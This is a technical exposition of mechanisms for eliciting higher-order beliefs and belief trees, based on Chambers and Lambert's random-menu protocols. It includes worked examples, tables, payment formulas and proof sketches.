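She now has to keep both A and B secret until he has reported q, for the same reason as in the simpler protocol. If he knew that A had already ended the protocol, he could report any posterior without affecting what he receives. If he knew that he had kept the menu and that B was 0.5, he would get the ticket whether he reported 0.51 or 0.99. When he doesn't know the numbers, any misreport might lead her to choose the wrong item. If she wants only his second-order belief, she can reveal A and B as soon as he has announced it.

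### The same payment without random draws

The elicitor can replace the two draws with their average. At each value of B, the payments of A contribute ½(1 − φ²) on average. With probability φ the agent keeps the menu, which gives him the ticket if B is below q and a sure B if it is above. Adding these up over all values of B gives

π(F, q, x) = ∫₀¹ ½(1 − φ(B, F)²) dB + ∫₀^q x φ(B, F) dB + ∫_q¹ B φ(B, F) dB.

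The last two integrals are a score for q of the kind Schervish described, built from offers of the ticket at every price. Here the weight on price B is φ(B, F), the probability that the choice at that price still matters when she draws A.

Suppose the agent has announced F, truthfully or not, and now believes he passed with probability p. Raising his report q past a price B replaces a sure payment of B with a ticket worth p, which changes his expected payment in proportion to φ(B, F)(p − B). He therefore gains by raising q while it is below p and loses by raising it further. Since φ(B, F) is positive at every price above zero, his only best report is q = p, whichever F he announced. The announcement affects only how much he loses by misreporting p.

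For example, suppose Agent C found the test easy and now believes 0.8. If he announced his second-order belief honestly before the test, reporting 0.5 instead of 0.8 would lower his expected payoff by 0.0315. If he claimed that he would certainly stay at 0.5, reporting 0.5 would still lower it by 0.027, so he has no reason to keep up the lie.

The payment can also arrive in three instalments if the agent cares only about his average total, not when he receives it. Suppose the ticket pays $1. If Agent C is honest, he receives about 26 cents as soon as he announces F. If he later reports 0.8, he immediately gets another 16 cents, plus 49 cents if he passes. If he reports 0.2, he immediately gets another 37 cents, plus 10 cents if he passes. The last instalment depends on the forecast, the posterior and the grade together, so the payments cannot be regrouped into two separate scores.

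Since every payment lies between 0 and 1, the elicitor can instead use it as the agent's probability of winning a prize, which removes the effect of the agent's attitude to risk. Chambers and Lambert recommend the averaged form for grading forecasting models, where nobody has to understand the formula and random draws would only add noise to the grades.

### How the two reports work together

Under the averaged payment, an agent making the early announcement in effect chooses between fixed money now and a larger stake in what happens later. If he announces that he will learn more, he raises φ, which lowers the first integral, the part that doesn't depend on any later event, and raises the weights on the later score. The table shows the result for Agent C, who reports his posterior honestly in all three cases.

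| Announcement | Fixed part | Expected later part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 0.2917 | 0.4414 | 0.7331 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 (true) | 0.2647 | 0.4707 | 0.7353 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.2083 | 0.5233 | 0.7317 |

Agent C could raise his expected later payment by claiming that he will learn everything, but he would give up more in fixed money than he gained. An agent who really will learn everything gains enough from the larger stake to make up for the fixed money he gives up.

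No sum of two separate scores can offer this choice, because the early announcement could then change only a fixed bonus if later reports are to stay honest. Under the averaged payment, the most the agent can expect after the test is the fixed part plus

∫₀¹ max(p, B) φ(B, F) dB.

This curve, as a function of p, bends more sharply when φ(p, F) is larger. The agent gains more from spread-out posteriors when the curve bends more sharply, so agents with different second-order beliefs prefer different curves.

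Chambers and Lambert show where the temptation to manipulate goes by writing the same payment as

½ + ∫₀¹ (max(q, B) − ½φ)φ dB + ∫₀^q (x − q)φ dB,

where φ stands for φ(B, F). The first integral scores the early announcement as a forecast of max(q, B), the later value of each menu. If it were the agent's only payment, he would inflate his posterior. A higher q raises max(q, B) at every price below q, so a small increase earns him ∫₀^q φ dB per unit.

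The second integral scores q against the grade. An agent who believes p expects (p − q)∫₀^q φ dB from it. A small increase in q lowers this by the ∫₀^q φ dB that he gained from the first integral and adds (p − q)φ(q, F), so only the added amount is left. It is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above, so he does best to report q = p. The gain and the loss cancel because both integrals use the same weights. If the elicitor had fixed the weights in the second integral before hearing F, the gain and the loss would generally differ, and the agent would overstate or understate his posterior.

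When the elicitor added a Matheson-Winkler score to a quadratic score, the agent who thought every posterior from 0 to 1 equally likely could gain a good deal by misreporting. Under the averaged payment, the same strategies lowered his expected payment. The table gives the change in his expected payment compared with reporting honestly at both dates.

| Forecast before the test | Report after the test | Two scores added | Averaged payment |
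|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Halfway between true posterior and 0.5 | +0.042 | −0.007 |
| 0.5 for certain | True posterior | −0.083 | −0.002 |
| 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | +0.083 | −0.025 |

The two columns use different scales, but the signs of their amounts can be compared. Reporting 0.5 at both dates is this agent's best strategy under the added scores, but it costs the agent the most of the three strategies under the averaged payment.

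The classical way to construct such a payment is to start from a convex function and take its tangents. Chambers and Lambert give two reasons why this is hard for second-order beliefs. First, the function must be defined on all distributions over posteriors, which makes its tangents difficult to calculate. Second, only some convex functions work. The tangent at F assigns a payment to each posterior, and that payment must be convex in the posterior because it is what the agent can expect from his best later report. Random menus always meet this condition, because max(p, B) is convex in p for each B, and a sum of convex functions with positive weights is also convex.

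### The two-stage quadratic rule of 2014

In their 2014 working paper, Chambers and Lambert built the protocol from options to sell. Their example was the ski trip, in which a forecaster will revise his probability of snow on Wednesday. The elicitor draws a price s between 0 and 1. On Wednesday the forecaster may sell her, at that price, a ticket that pays 1 if it snows. If he sells, he ends up with s minus the ticket's payoff, so he sells only if his posterior P is below s. On Sunday the option is therefore worth E[max(0, s − P)], which equals the integral from 0 to s of F, the cumulative distribution function of P.

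The elicitor draws a sure amount between −1 and 1 and gives him either that amount or the option, whichever is better according to the F he announced. On Wednesday he reports his posterior, and if he has the option, she decides for him whether to sell at the price s. She tells him neither the sure amount nor s until the outcome is known. Averaging over both draws gives the two-stage quadratic scoring rule. A false announcement of F again lowers his expected score in proportion to the average squared error in the option's value, and the later score weights the price s in proportion to 1 plus the option's value.

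She needs the negative amounts to keep the later report honest. Suppose the forecaster claims that he will certainly stay at 0.5. An option to sell at 0.3 would then be worthless, since he would never use it. If the sure amounts ran only from 0 to 1, she would always pay him the sure amount instead of giving him an option to sell at any price below 0.5. If his probability then fell to 0.2, he would earn as much by reporting 0.5 as by telling the truth. When she draws a negative amount, he gets the option even if she calculates its value as zero, so he has some chance of getting the option at every price.

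The 2018 version removes this complication by replacing the option to do nothing with a sure payment of B. Every menu is then worth at least B, so the later report matters at every price even if both random numbers lie between 0 and 1. The agent also can no longer lose money. In the earlier version, a forecaster who had sold a ticket at 0.3 would owe 0.7 if it snowed.

The later protocol also requires less trust when the elicitor wants only the second-order belief. In the 2014 version she makes both choices out of the forecaster's sight, and Chambers and Lambert note that he cannot check whether she chose in his interest. The averaged rule avoids this because he can calculate every payment from his own reports and the weather. In the 2018 version with random draws, she can show the agent A and B once he has announced F, and he then chooses for himself between the ticket and the sure payment.

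## Several outcomes, unknown timing and more than one signal

The protocol in which the elicitor draws a fixed sum A and a sure payment B assumes that the outcome is a pass or a fail and that the agent receives one signal on a known date. Without these assumptions, the agent has more to report. Two agents with different beliefs can then agree on the value of every offer in the protocol, so the elicitor has to draw from a wider range of offers. Chambers and Lambert work out four such cases.

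### Snow, rain or dry

Suppose Saturday may bring snow, rain or dry weather. On Wednesday the forecaster will hold three probabilities, P₁ for snow, P₂ for rain and P₃ for dry. On Sunday, his second-order belief is a distribution over such triples. The elicitor can elicit a single first-order belief about three outcomes by adding up three quadratic scores, one for each outcome. If she similarly ran the A-and-B protocol three times, once for each kind of weather, she would learn the distribution of each probability on its own, but not which values occur together.

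Agents G and H in the table both think their probability of snow is equally likely to end at 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1. They differ in what they would then believe about rain and dry weather. The last two columns show the value of a bet that pays 60 cents for snow, 40 cents for rain and nothing for dry weather.

| Snow | Rain and dry, Agent G | Rain and dry, Agent H | Bet's value to G | Bet's value to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
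| 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

For each kind of weather, G and H both expect to end at a probability of 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1 with equal chances, so running a separate protocol for each kind would not distinguish them. Letting each agent choose on Wednesday between the bet and a sure 42 cents would. That choice is worth 44 cents to G but only 42 cents to H, because H will never value the bet at more than 42 cents.

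The elicitor doesn't know in advance which bet she will need, so she draws the weights at random too. With n possible outcomes, she draws n numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and divides each by their total to get weights C₁, …, Cₙ that add up to 1. She also draws A and B, and from the announced second-order belief she calculates

E[max(B, C₁P₁ + … + CₙPₙ)].

If A is at least this value, she pays A. Otherwise, the agent chooses on Wednesday between B and a ticket. On Saturday she picks one outcome at random, choosing outcome i with probability Cᵢ, and the ticket pays 1 if that outcome occurred. He knows the probabilities Cᵢ when he chooses, but she must not have picked the outcome yet. If he knew the ticket was for snow, only his probability of snow would matter, and the protocol would again fail to elicit how the three probabilities move together.

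For any fixed weights, the weighted sum C₁P₁ + … + CₙPₙ lies between 0 and 1 and takes the place of the posterior in the pass-or-fail case. An agent who announces a false belief therefore loses half the squared error in the value of the choice, averaged over B and the weights. This loss is zero only if the announced belief gives the correct distribution for every weighted sum.

The proof then needs the Cramér-Wold theorem, which says that the distributions of all weighted sums of a list of random numbers determine their joint distribution. A medical scanner uses a similar fact to reconstruct a body from X-rays taken at many angles. The theorem has a short proof for probabilities. Expanding the average of a power of the weighted sum gives a total of averages of products such as P₁²P₂, each multiplied by a known function of the weights. The totals for all weights determine each of these averages,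 and together the averages determine the joint distribution because probabilities are bounded. Agents G and H show why products of two probabilities are not enough. They have the same means, variances and correlations, and first differ in the average of P₁²P₂, which is 0.041 for G and 0.031 for H.

The theorem allows negative weights, while the elicitor draws only positive ones that add up to 1. This difference does not matter, because adding a constant to every weight and then rescaling can turn any weights into positive ones that add up to 1. Since the probabilities add up to 1, adding the constant shifts the weighted sum by that constant. Rescaling multiplies the sum by the same factor as the weights.

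In their 2014 working paper, Chambers and Lambert wrote that the theorem generally fails for larger sets of outcomes, such as all the temperatures in a range, and they used richer menus for those sets. That seems too cautious for a bounded range. By the theorem, the distributions of all single bets determine the joint distribution of any finite number of bets, and those joint distributions determine the second-order belief.

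### A signal with no fixed date

A forecaster may not know when new data will reach him. Suppose the data will move his probability of snow from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, and will arrive on Tuesday with probability 0.2, Wednesday with probability 0.4, or Thursday with probability 0.4. The elicitor will not see the data arrive, but she wants to know how much he expects to learn and when.

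If she always makes him choose on the same day, she cannot tell these two things apart. He has a 0.6 chance of having the data by Wednesday, so on Sunday he expects his Wednesday estimate of the probability of snow to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A second forecaster might be sure to receive data on Wednesday and expect the same three estimates with the same chances, so no choice due on Wednesday can distinguish the two forecasters.

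Chambers and Lambert therefore draw the date of the choice at random, along with A and B. The agent announces his second-order belief F, for the time when he has the signal, and a distribution over the dates on which it may arrive. Let gₜ be the probability that it has arrived by date t, and let p be his prior. A choice on date t between the ticket and a sure B is then worth

gₜ φ(B, F) + (1 − gₜ) max(B, p),

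where φ(B, F) is, as before, the value of that choice to someone who has the signal. With B at 0.5, the two forecasters' values are:

| Date of the choice | Chance that the first forecaster has his data | Value to the first forecaster | Value to the second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Wednesday | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Thursday | 1 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

On the last date, the signal has certainly arrived, so the values of the choice at different levels of B determine F. Once F is known, the values on earlier dates determine gₜ. A false announcement of F or gₜ therefore gives the choice a wrong value on some date for some range of B. If the first forecaster claimed that his data would certainly arrive on Tuesday, the elicitor would value Tuesday's choice at 0.65 instead of 0.53. Whenever A fell between 0.53 and 0.65, the forecaster would keep a choice worth less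 to him than A.

The method cannot elicit the arrival date from an agent who expects the signal to leave his probability unchanged, a case Chambers and Lambert exclude. The formula also assumes that how much the forecaster learns from the signal does not depend on when it arrives, and that he learns nothing about the weather by waiting. Both assumptions may fail in practice. If a weather station tends to publish late before a storm, each day without data slightly raises the forecaster's probability of snow, so he receives a signal every day rather than just once.

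The elicitor can also learn the posterior by asking for the current probability in every period and paying a separate quadratic score for it. The agent cannot increase one payment by misreporting for the other, because the elicitor never scores his early announcement against these later reports and his choice between B and the ticket is separate from them.

When several signals may arrive at any moment, the elicitor can set random deadlines. In Chambers and Lambert's 2021 supplement, the agent keeps his reported beliefs up to date at every moment, while the elicitor draws a number of choices and a deadline for each, and keeps them secret. The chance that a deadline falls at any given moment is zero, so a lie about that moment alone would not change his expected payoff. Chambers and Lambert therefore assume that his beliefs do not jump immediately after any given moment. If the belief trees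 he reports are wrong at one moment, they are then also wrong for a short time afterward, and a deadline may fall within that time.

### Jointly normal signals

Suppose now that the outcome is Saturday's temperature, X. The agent receives a signal on each of several dates, and each signal may consist of readings from many instruments. Assume that X and all the readings are jointly normal, meaning every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. A signal then changes the agent's estimate of the temperature, but the remaining variance depends only on the instruments' accuracy, not on their readings.

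For example, suppose that on Sunday the forecaster expects 0 degrees, with a variance of 6. On Wednesday he will take a reading equal to the temperature plus an error with a variance of 3. His new estimate will be two thirds of the reading, and the remaining variance will be 1/(1/6 + 1/3) = 2, whatever the reading is. On Sunday he therefore expects Wednesday's estimate to be normally distributed around 0, with a variance of 6 − 2 = 4.

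In general, the variance of the next estimate around the current one equals the drop in the remaining variance. The current estimate and a list of remaining variances therefore describe the agent's whole belief tree. At the start, he announces σ₀², the variance before any signal, and σₜ², the variance he expects to remain after the signal in each period t. In each period he also reports his current estimate, μₜ.

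In the randomised version, the elicitor knows an upper limit σ²ₘₐₓ on the variance. After seeing the temperature x, she picks one of the T periods in which the agent gave an estimate, each with the same probability, and draws A uniformly between 0 and σ²ₘₐₓ. The agent starts with a sum K and loses either A or the squared error of his estimate for that period, (μₜ − x)². He expects the squared error to be σₜ², so she takes A if it is below σₜ² and the squared error otherwise. Averaged over A, his loss for period t is

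(1/σ²ₘₐₓ) × [½σₜ⁴ + (σ²ₘₐₓ − σₜ²)(μₜ − x)²].

The first term in the brackets is the integral of A from 0 to σₜ², and the second covers the remaining values of A, for which he loses the squared error. Averaging over the periods divides the total by T. Multiplying the whole payment by Tσ²ₘₐₓ and again writing K for the constant gives the payment without random draws:

K + Σ [(σₜ² − σ²ₘₐₓ)(μₜ − x)² − ½σₜ⁴],

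where the sum runs over t = 0, …, T − 1.

In the example, let σ²ₘₐₓ be 10. The forecaster announces variances of 6 and 2 and estimates 0 degrees on Sunday. On Wednesday he reads 3 degrees and changes his estimate to 2, and on Saturday the temperature is 3 degrees. Sunday's estimate reduces his payment by 4 × 9 + 18 = 54, and Wednesday's reduces it by 8 × 1 + 2 = 10, so he receives K − 64. Under the randomised version, he loses 5.4 on average if the elicitor picks Sunday and 1 if she picks Wednesday, for an average of 3.2. Multiplying this by Tσ²ₘₐₓ = 20 gives the same total, 64.

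The 2018 draft by Chambers and Lambert has a square on the first bracket, (σₜ² − σ²ₘₐₓ). This must be a misprint, because the integral does not produce a square, and with the square the agent would earn more the further his estimate was from the actual temperature.

To see why he announces the variances honestly, let vₜ be the true remaining variance in period t. If his estimates are honest, the expected squared error is vₜ, so he expects that period's term to be

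(σₜ² − σ²ₘₐₓ)vₜ − ½σₜ⁴ = ½vₜ² − σ²ₘₐₓvₜ − ½(σₜ² − vₜ)².

Only the last part depends on the variance he announces, and it is largest when σₜ² = vₜ. If he claims a variance of 2 for Sunday instead of 6, his fixed charge falls from 18 to 2. But the weight on his squared error rises from 4 to 8, which adds 4 × 6 = 24 to his average loss, so he is worse off by 8 on average.

He also has no reason to misstate his estimates, even if he has lied about the variances. Each squared error has a fixed weight, σ²ₘₐₓ − σₜ², so his best report is his true estimate as long as the weight is positive. The elicitor should therefore set the limit, σ²ₘₐₓ, above any variance he might plausibly have and accept only announcements below it. If he announced a variance at the limit, the weight would be zero and he could report any estimate. If he announced one above it, the weight would be negative and he would want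 his estimate to be as wrong as possible.

The agent could instead describe the joint distribution of the readings and the temperature, then report the readings themselves. The elicitor would calculate the estimates and variances and pay him by the same rule. But then reporting honestly later is optimal only if he was honest at the start. Suppose he had claimed that the error variance was 2 instead of 3. The elicitor would give his reading a weight of 3/4 instead of 2/3, so after reading 3 degrees he would report about 2.67 to bring her estimate down to 2. Reporting his estimate directly avoids this problem.

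### Two signals in a row

With normal signals, the agent knows from the start how much each signal will reduce his uncertainty. In other settings, he may have to wait for the first signal to find out how informative the second will be. In an earlier example, the first signal leaves the agent's probability at 0.5, but he learns from it whether the second will move that probability to 0.45 or 0.55, or to 0.1 or 0.9. His third-order belief is a tree with two branches, one for each second-order belief he may hold after the first signal.

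The natural way to extend the A-and-B protocol is to add one more random number and one more choice. The agent announces his tree, and the elicitor draws A, B and C uniformly between 0 and 1. She calculates the value of continuing from the tree, and he receives A if A is at least as large as that value. Otherwise, he sees the first signal and can either stop and take B or continue. If he continues, he sees the second signal and chooses between a sure C and a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. He takes the ticket only if his posterior is above C.

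If his second-order belief after the first signal is F, continuing is worth φ(C, F). Continuing at the start is therefore worth the average of max(B, φ(C, F)) over the branches of his tree. In the example, with C at 0.5, continuing after the first signal is worth 0.525 if the second signal will move his probability only slightly and 0.7 if the signal will move it a lot, so the protocol can distinguish the two branches.

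Yet Chambers and Lambert give two trees that it cannot tell apart. Each has two equally likely branches after the first signal, with these probabilities for the final posterior:

| Branch | Posterior 0 | Posterior 1/3 | Posterior 2/3 | Posterior 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree I, branch a | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Tree I, branch b | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tree II, branch a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
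| Tree II, branch b | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The next table gives the value of continuing in each branch at several thresholds.

| Threshold C | Tree I, a | Tree I, b | Tree II, a | Tree II, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 1/6 | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.583 | 0.625 | 0.583 |
| 2/3 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.667 |

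At every threshold, the two trees have the same pair of values. In Tree I, the value curves of the two branches meet at a threshold of 1/3. Each branch of Tree II follows one of these curves up to that point and the other beyond it. Since all the branches are equally likely, the average of max(B, φ(C, F)) is the same for both trees at every B and C. The elicitor would make the same decision for either announcement, whatever numbers she drew, so an agent who held Tree I could announce Tree II without losing anything.

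The protocol fails for the same reason that separate protocols for snow, rain and dry weather do. It reveals the distribution of the value of continuing at each threshold, but not which values at different thresholds belong to the same branch. In Tree I, the branch with the higher value at a threshold of 0 also has the higher value at 2/3, whereas in Tree II it has the lower value at 2/3.

Chambers and Lambert offer two remedies. The first keeps the protocol but restricts the beliefs the agent may hold. They require that for any finite list of allowed second-order beliefs, there is a threshold at which continuing has a different value under each belief. At that threshold, the value of continuing identifies the branch. As with a single signal, the slope of the value of going on, as B rises, then gives the probability of each branch, so two different trees must have different values at some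 B. The four branches of Trees I and II violate the condition because at every threshold some of them have equal values.

The restriction is reasonable when the agent learns from the first signal only how informative the second will be, and his possible second-order beliefs run in order from the least to the most spread out. Chambers and Lambert give signals ordered by informativeness as a case that meets their condition, but taken literally, this is not always true. Suppose the agent has three possible second-order beliefs, with posteriors {0.15, 0.85}, {0.05, 0.25, 0.85} and {0.05, 0.25, 0.75, 0.95}, where each belief after the first splits one posterior of the previous belief into two equally likely ones. The first split changes the value of continuing only at thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25, and the second only between 0.75 and 0.95, so no single threshold separates all three beliefs.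 The protocol still works, because thresholds in the lower range reveal the probability of the least spread-out belief and those in the upper range reveal the probability of the most spread-out one. The remaining probability belongs to the belief in between.

The other remedy allows any tree but mixes several thresholds in one offer. The elicitor draws N thresholds C₁, …, C_N and random weights D₁, …, D_N that add up to 1. If the agent continues after the first signal, she picks threshold Cᵢ with probability Dᵢ before he makes his final choice. When he decides whether to continue, he knows the thresholds and weights but not which threshold she will pick. Continuing is therefore worth D₁φ(C₁, F) + … + D_Nφ(C_N, F) to him.

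A mixture of just two thresholds is enough to distinguish Tree I from Tree II. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 0 or 2/3. Continuing is then worth 0.583 in branch a of Tree I and 0.500 in branch b, but 0.542 in both branches of Tree II. If B is 0.542, continuing at the start is worth 0.5625 to an agent who holds Tree I and 0.542 to one who holds Tree II. An agent who held Tree I but announced Tree II would lose whenever A fell between these two values. With these thresholds and this B, the lie would reduce his payoff by only about 0.0002 on average over A, so he has little incentive to get such details right.

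The general proof shows that some mixture always gives every branch a different value. For any two different second-order beliefs, some threshold gives different values of continuing. The proof starts with one threshold and, whenever two branches are tied, adds a little weight on a threshold that separates them. A small enough weight breaks the tie without creating new ones. No ties remain after finitely many steps, so the argument for the restricted case applies. Nearby thresholds and weights also work, so the elicitor has a positive probability of drawing a suitable mixture.

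If no tree has more than K branches after the first signal, the true tree and a false one have at most 2K branches between them. These branches form at most K(2K − 1) pairs, so N = 2K² thresholds are enough. With K = 2, the elicitor draws eight thresholds and eight weights, in addition to A and B. If she cannot put a limit on K, she draws N at random from a distribution with no upper limit, so she could draw enough thresholds whichever two trees are compared.

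## The general protocol for any number of periods

Suppose someone has tossed a coin and will show the result in a year. Until then, an agent will receive private news about it on ten dates, each time as readings from twenty instruments. The elicitor wants him to say at the start what he expects to learn about the coin and when, and then to report what he learns on each date. She will only ever observe heads or tails. Chambers and Lambert use a coin toss like this to explain why the general problem is difficult: the agent's information can grow without limit while the elicitor's evidence stays the same.

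The elicitor cannot tell from the coin whether the agent told the truth, because heads and tails are both possible under nearly any beliefs he might report. But a payment that depends on the coin is worth different amounts to agents with different beliefs, so the elicitor can still learn from the agent's choices. It is hard to find choices that separate every pair of beliefs. Even with two signals, the obvious choices between sure payments and a ticket failed. The general protocol avoids having to search for the right choices by drawing from all finite menus.

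### Belief trees and menus of every order

A belief of order 1 is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a belief of order k + 1 is a distribution over beliefs of order k. If the periods run from 0 to T and everyone sees the outcome in period T, the agent's belief tree in period t has order T − t. With two private signals, T is 3, so the agent reports a belief of order 3 before the first signal, a belief of order 2 after it, and a plain probability of heads after the second.

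Menus have the same recursive structure. A menu of order 1 is a set of securities, which here have payments between 0 and 1, and a menu of order k > 1 is a set of menus of order k − 1. The owner of a menu picks one item from it now, one item from the chosen submenu in the next period, and so on until he holds a single security. A menu is finite if it and all the menus inside it have finitely many items.

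This is a small menu of order 3 for the coin:

| Before any signal | After the first signal | After the second signal | Pays on heads | Pays on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P1 | Sure payment (only item) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| P | P2 | Bet on heads | 1 | 0 |
| P | P2 | Bet on tails | 0 | 1 |
| Q | Q1 (only item) | Safer bet on heads | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Q | Q1 (only item) | Safer bet on tails | 0.3 | 0.9 |

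The elicitor calculates a menu's value by working backward. The value of a menu of order 1 is the highest expected payment among its securities. For a menu of order k, she averages each submenu's value over the trees the agent may hold in the next period and takes the highest average.

The two agents who faced a menu of menus earlier now have beliefs about the coin, both starting at 0.5. Agent J will learn from the first signal whether the second will move his belief a little, to 0.45 or 0.55, or a lot, to 0.1 or 0.9. Agent K will learn nothing from the first signal. P is the choice they faced earlier, in units of $10, so it is worth 0.75 to Agent J and 0.725 to Agent K. Q leaves nothing to decide after the first signal and is worth 0.735 to both. Agent J therefore chooses P, and Agent K chooses Q.

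The A-and-B protocol for one signal also fits this description. It draws menus of order 2 that each contain two submenus, one with only the sure payment A and the other with the sure payment B and a ticket.

### How the protocol runs

Before the agent reports anything, the elicitor draws a finite menu of order T at random and keeps it to herself. In each period, he reports his current belief tree, and she picks the item in her current menu that is worth most to someone with that tree. She breaks ties at random. The item she picks after his last report is a security, and she pays him whatever it yields once the outcome is known.

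Suppose she has drawn the menu in the table, and Agent J reports honestly. From his first report she calculates 0.75 for P and 0.735 for Q, so she takes P. He learns from the first signal that the second will change his probability of heads a lot. He reports that he expects it to end up at 0.1 or 0.9, and she takes P2. After the second signal his probability is 0.9, so she takes the bet on heads, and he receives 1 if the coin shows heads.

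If Agent J had announced Agent K's tree at the start, she would have taken Q, which is worth 0.015 less to him however well he reports afterward. If Agent K had announced Agent J's tree, he would have gotten P and lost 0.010. Other false reports would lower the agent's payoff under other menus. Since the agent does not know which menu she has drawn, he does best to report a tree that would lead her to the right choice from every menu.

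### Why the elicitor hides the draw

Suppose she told Agent J that she had taken Q. Q1 is the only item in Q, so his next report could not affect his pay, and he could say anything about what he expected from the second signal. His last report would affect his pay only through whether it was above or below 0.5. Reporting honestly would still be one of his best strategies, but no longer the only one.

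As with a single signal, if she keeps the menu hidden until the outcome is known, the agent has to trust her choices without being able to check them. He might reasonably worry that she will save money by choosing badly for him.

She can remove most of this worry by collecting all his reports before she draws the menu, then working through it using the reports in order. Chambers and Lambert consider this the more natural reading of the protocol. This order gives the agent the same chances of each payment, and she has nothing to hide while he is reporting. Afterward, she can show him the menu so he can check each choice against his reports. He still has to trust that she drew the menu from the distribution she promised, but she could use dice or published lottery numbers for the draw.

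Paying the average over all menus would again remove the need for trust, but the average has no compact formula for general menus. A practical compromise is to draw a thousand menus after the last report and pay their average result. The incentives stay the same, and the agent's payment depends less on luck.

### Drawing menus by computer

In their supplement, Chambers and Lambert give an algorithm for outcomes that fall into finitely many categories. It first draws the number of items in the menu at random from a Poisson distribution whose mean the elicitor sets. It fills each place with a submenu drawn the same way, and continues down to the securities. Each security has one payment for every possible outcome, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The algorithm then uses the reported trees to find the best item at each level and returns the payment of the last security chosen.

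If the mean is 3, a menu of order 3 contains 27 securities on average, which a computer can handle easily. But with the same mean and ten signals, T is 11 and the average rises to about 177,000. The trees also grow with the number of periods, and the program has to value each submenu on every branch it might reach.

The algorithm needs two corrections. A Poisson count can be zero, which leaves an empty menu, so the program should redraw in that case. (In the 2014 paper, the counts start at 1.) The printed loop also starts at period 1 instead of period 0, so it makes one choice too few and never uses the agent's first report.

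The agent doesn't have to describe his beliefs as a tree. A weather forecaster, for example, would find it easier to give probability densities for future measurements. The program can accept any description from which it can compute the best choice in a menu.

### Why every lie costs something

For any single menu, the elicitor makes the choices that are best for an agent with the reported beliefs, so an honest agent always gets the most that the menu can give him. Honesty is therefore a best strategy whichever menu the elicitor draws. Chambers and Lambert prove in two steps that it is the only one. They first show that for any two different trees, there is a finite menu from which agents with those trees would choose differently. They then show that the elicitor has a positive probability of drawing a menu close enough to that one.

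The first step is complicated by the fact that a menu's value next period is always a convex function of the agent's next belief, because the agent picks the best item on the menu. If the elicitor could instead offer an item whose value was any continuous function of that belief, the step would be easy. For any two different distributions, some continuous function has a different average under each, so she could offer an item with that value, along with a sure payment halfway between the two averages.

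The solution is to look at differences between menu values. Starting from two menus, one can form others:

- the owner picks one item from each menu and collects both, which adds the two values;
- the owner gets a fixed fraction or multiple of every payment, which scales the value;
- the owner picks from the two menus combined, which gives the larger of the two values.

Adding or scaling differences between menu values therefore also gives a difference between menu values. So does taking the larger of two differences, because max(a − b, c − d) = max(a + d, b + c) − (b + d).

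The proof then uses the Stone-Weierstrass theorem. The theorem states that a family of continuous functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if it contains the constants, is closed under these operations, and includes, for any two points, a function that takes different values at them. For the agent's last probability of heads, the family consists of all functions whose graphs are made of straight pieces, and enough short pieces can follow any curve. If two second-order beliefs gave every menu the same value, they would also give every continuous function the same average, so they would be the same belief. Any two different second-order beliefs therefore give different values to at least one menu, which satisfies the theorem's condition on pairs of points at the next level. The same argument applies to third-order and higher-order beliefs.

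A wider choice of menus can separate Trees I and II, which the protocol with the random numbers A, B and C could not separate. In that protocol, the last choice was always between a ticket and a sure payment. Suppose it is instead between a ticket and a security that pays 1/3 plus half of what the ticket pays. This menu separates the trees just as an equal mixture of the thresholds 0 and 2/3 did, because it comes from adding half of the simple menu for each threshold and dropping the items nobody would choose.

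The second step requires the elicitor to draw menus from a distribution with full support, meaning that for every finite menu, she has a positive probability of drawing one arbitrarily close to it. Two menus are close if every item in each has a close counterpart in the other, and two securities are close if their payments are nearly equal. Suppose the agent lies in period t. The proof takes the menu that separates his true tree from the false one and wraps it in single-item menus, so the elicitor has no choice to make before period t. In any menu close enough to this one, all the choices before period t lead to nearly the same menu, so the false report makes the elicitor choose wrongly whatever the agent said earlier. The lie lowers his expected payment under these menus, and no other menu can make up for the loss, because lying never gains him anything.

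The proof does not show how large the loss is. In the example with P and Q, the two agents still choose differently if every payment changes by less than 0.005. But the chance that ten uniform random numbers each fall that close to the corresponding payment in the table is below 1 in 10²¹. Many other menus also separate Agents J and K, so the true loss is larger than this suggests, but it may still be very small. Under the protocol with A, B and C, whose offers suit these two agents well, Agent J would lose only about 0.000015 on average by announcing Agent K's tree.

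### Whether the decisive menu might never come up

Drawing at random could fail if only one choice separated two beliefs. For example, if the collection has one choice for each number between 0 and 1, and only the choice numbered 0.37 separates a certain pair, a uniform draw has zero probability of selecting it. The elicitor could give that choice a positive probability if she knew it mattered. But if each choice were the only one separating some pair of beliefs, no distribution would work, because a distribution can give positive probability to only countably many choices.

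This danger does not keep growing with the number of periods. Each period adds a layer to the belief tree, but Chambers and Lambert point out that the complexity soon stops growing, because an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 can describe a tree of any order.

One such list comes from the finite menus of a given order whose payments are fractions. There are only countably many of these menus, so one can number them and list each one's value to the agent. For any two different trees, some finite menu has different values, and rounding its payments to nearby fractions preserves the difference. The list of values therefore identifies the tree. The same kind of list works for trees of any order.

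The same fact explains why a random draw works. If the elicitor gives the first menu on the list a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, every menu on it has a positive probability of being drawn. If she draws payments uniformly instead, as in the algorithm, any particular menu with a real choice in it has probability zero, but the method still works because nearby menus separate the same trees.

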